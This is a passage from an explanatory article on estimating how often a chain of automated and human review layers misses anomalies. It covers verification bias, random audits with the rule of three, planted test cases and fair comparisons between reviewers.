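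An organisation choosing between AI systems can apply the same principle before it deploys one. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set a target for the combination of AI and human reviewer, then look for the cheapest rule for deciding which cases the person reviews. They choose the rule on one set of cases and test it on another, because results on the first set will overstate how well the best of many rules performs.

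In a test on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether an intensive care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, GPT-5.4 alone was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. GPT-5.4 therefore needed 96 more reviews per 1,000 audits, despite its slightly higher accuracy alone.

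### A table of joint outcomes

A total doesn't show which layer to improve or whether a layer is worth its cost. For that, an organisation needs to run the layers on the same cases and count each combination of results. The 1,000 anomalies that the person and the automation each handled alone give this table:

| | Person caught | Person missed |
|---|---|---|
| Automation caught | 862 | 28 |
| Automation missed | 88 | 22 |

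As a backup, the person contributes the 88 anomalies that only the person caught, and the automation contributes the 28 that only it caught. These contributions can differ greatly from what each layer's solo accuracy suggests. In Yang's study, for example, the improved rules added nothing to the stack.

The number in the bottom right corner, the 22 joint misses, is the hardest to obtain. If both layers let an event pass, nobody normally checks whether it was an anomaly, so joint misses don't get recorded. Based on the other 978 anomalies alone, the automation's miss rate appears to be 9.0% instead of 11%, the person's appears to be 2.9% instead of 5%, and the joint miss rate appears to be zero.

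Filling the gap by assuming that the layers miss cases independently gives too low a count of joint misses. The other three cells would imply about three (28 × 88 / 862), a seventh of the real number. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* covers the same design in medicine, where two readers examine the same images and the readers' results are likely to be highly correlated.

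### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when the cases whose true status somebody checks are mostly those that a test has flagged. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. Most patients with an abnormal scan have a biopsy, and few of the others do:

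| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Patients who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers the biopsies found | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated cancers in the whole group | 67 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy. If cancer is equally common among the other patients with normal scans, the scan missed 50 cancers in total and detected 67 of 117, or 57%. Its miss rate is then about 43%, rather than the 9% measured among biopsied patients.

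The correction assumes that doctors chose patients for biopsy based on the scan result alone. If they picked those 40 patients because of other worrying signs, cancer would be rarer among the remaining 360, and the true detection rate would be higher than the corrected one.

Even when that assumption holds, the correction depends on very few cases. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the estimated detection rate would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a swab test for cervical cancer that reported a corrected detection rate of 100%. A single missed case would have lowered that estimate to 70%.

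They also simulated screening 5,000 people for a disease that affected 10% of them, with only 10% given a definitive check. The corrected results were about as precise as those from a study of 100 people who were all checked. Good screening reduces precision further, because it leaves few misses for the checks to find.

The bias is easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

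Fully checking unflagged cases is sometimes too dangerous or expensive. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had the definitive test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. Interval cancers serve the same purpose in breast screening. A weaker check of negative results can still make a test look better than it is, because the check may miss the same cases the test missed.

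### Random audits of closed cases

The direct remedy is to draw a random sample of the cases automation closed and have somebody check them thoroughly. A clean result is reassuring only if the sample is large enough. If a share x of closed cases is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n random cases is (1 − x)ⁿ. That chance is about 5% when x is 3/n, which gives the rule of three:

**no errors in n audited cases → 95% upper limit of about 3/n**

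| Cases audited without finding an error | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If the audit of 3,000 cases found one error, the upper limit would rise to about 0.16%.

An error rate below 0.1% can still mean missing a much larger share of real anomalies, because the rate is a share of all closed cases, most of which may be harmless. In the handover chain that received 10,000 events, automation cleared 8,560 as harmless. One error per 1,000 of those would be 8.6 missed anomalies, or nearly 0.9% of the 1,000 real ones. If only 100 of the events had been anomalies, the same limit would allow silent errors on more than 9% of them. An organisation should therefore convert the audit's result into the share s before using it in T = s + p·q.

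The rule also assumes a perfect auditor. An auditor who misses a fifth of the errors raises the limit from 0.1% to 0.125%, and one who is fooled by the same things as the automation could find no errors in a sample of any size. Auditors need more time or better information than the original decision had, and should not know what the automation decided. The cases also have to be independent. Three thousand closings caused by one faulty sensor count as a single test. An update can change how the automation errs, so results from the old version can't be assumed to hold for the new one.

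Auditing doubtful cases more heavily finds more errors for the same effort, but the analyst then needs to weight the results to estimate the error rate across the full set. The audit also needs a large enough sample of the cases that automation closed with high confidence. If automation closed 8,000 such cases and auditors found no errors in a sample of 200, as many as 1.5% of them, or 120 cases, could still be wrong.

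The same arithmetic limits what an organisation can learn by waiting for accidents. To show that its accident rate is below one per million flights, an airline would need about three million flights without an accident.

### Planted cases

Airports plant fake weapons partly to keep screeners alert, but planted cases can also measure how often a whole chain of safety layers misses what it should catch. The organisation knows how many cases it planted, so it can count the misses without searching through everything that got past. It can also repeat the same cases every year or use them to confirm that a layer is working at all.

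Test cases planted ahead of the automation measure the whole chain and can expose silent errors, whereas those planted in the reviewer's queue measure only the reviewer.

Tests with planted anomalies cannot measure how often real anomalies occur, or how well the chain catches kinds that nobody thought to plant. If a chain catches all 300 planted cases, it probably misses less than 1% of anomalies like them. But if only 80% of real anomalies are like them and the chain misses half of the others, it misses about 10% overall. Random audits can find the unexpected kinds, though they need far larger samples when anomalies are rare.

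### When stage figures are the right ones

When serious failures are too rare to count, an organisation has to estimate the total from its parts. It can get p from its logs, s from random audits and q from checking the cases people handled, then combine them.

Stage figures also help find the weak layer if each rate comes with the number of cases behind it. In the chain with 290 failures in 10,000, people account for 200 and automation for 90. Halving people's failure rate would prevent 100 failures, while halving automation's error rate would prevent 45. If automation closed far more cases or people received far fewer, halving automation's rate could prevent more failures.

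Staffing and training plans depend on the conditions at the later stage. The number of alerts and the time each one takes determine how many reviewers an organisation needs, and the kinds of case that reach reviewers determine what they should practise. Nash's 75% is also useful here, because it gives companies reason not to assume that automation will resolve their incidents unaided.

Managers may also want to compare reviewers, and for that they need matched cases. Here, reviewer A receives mostly hard cases and reviewer B mostly easy ones:

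| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on hard cases | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Failures on easy cases | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All failures | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

Reviewer A fails almost twice as often as reviewer B overall but does better on both hard and easy cases. With an equal mix of the two, A would fail on 22.5% and B on 30%. Assigning cases to reviewers at random removes the need to sort the cases by difficulty. The comparison is more precise if both reviewers also judge some of the same cases without conferring.
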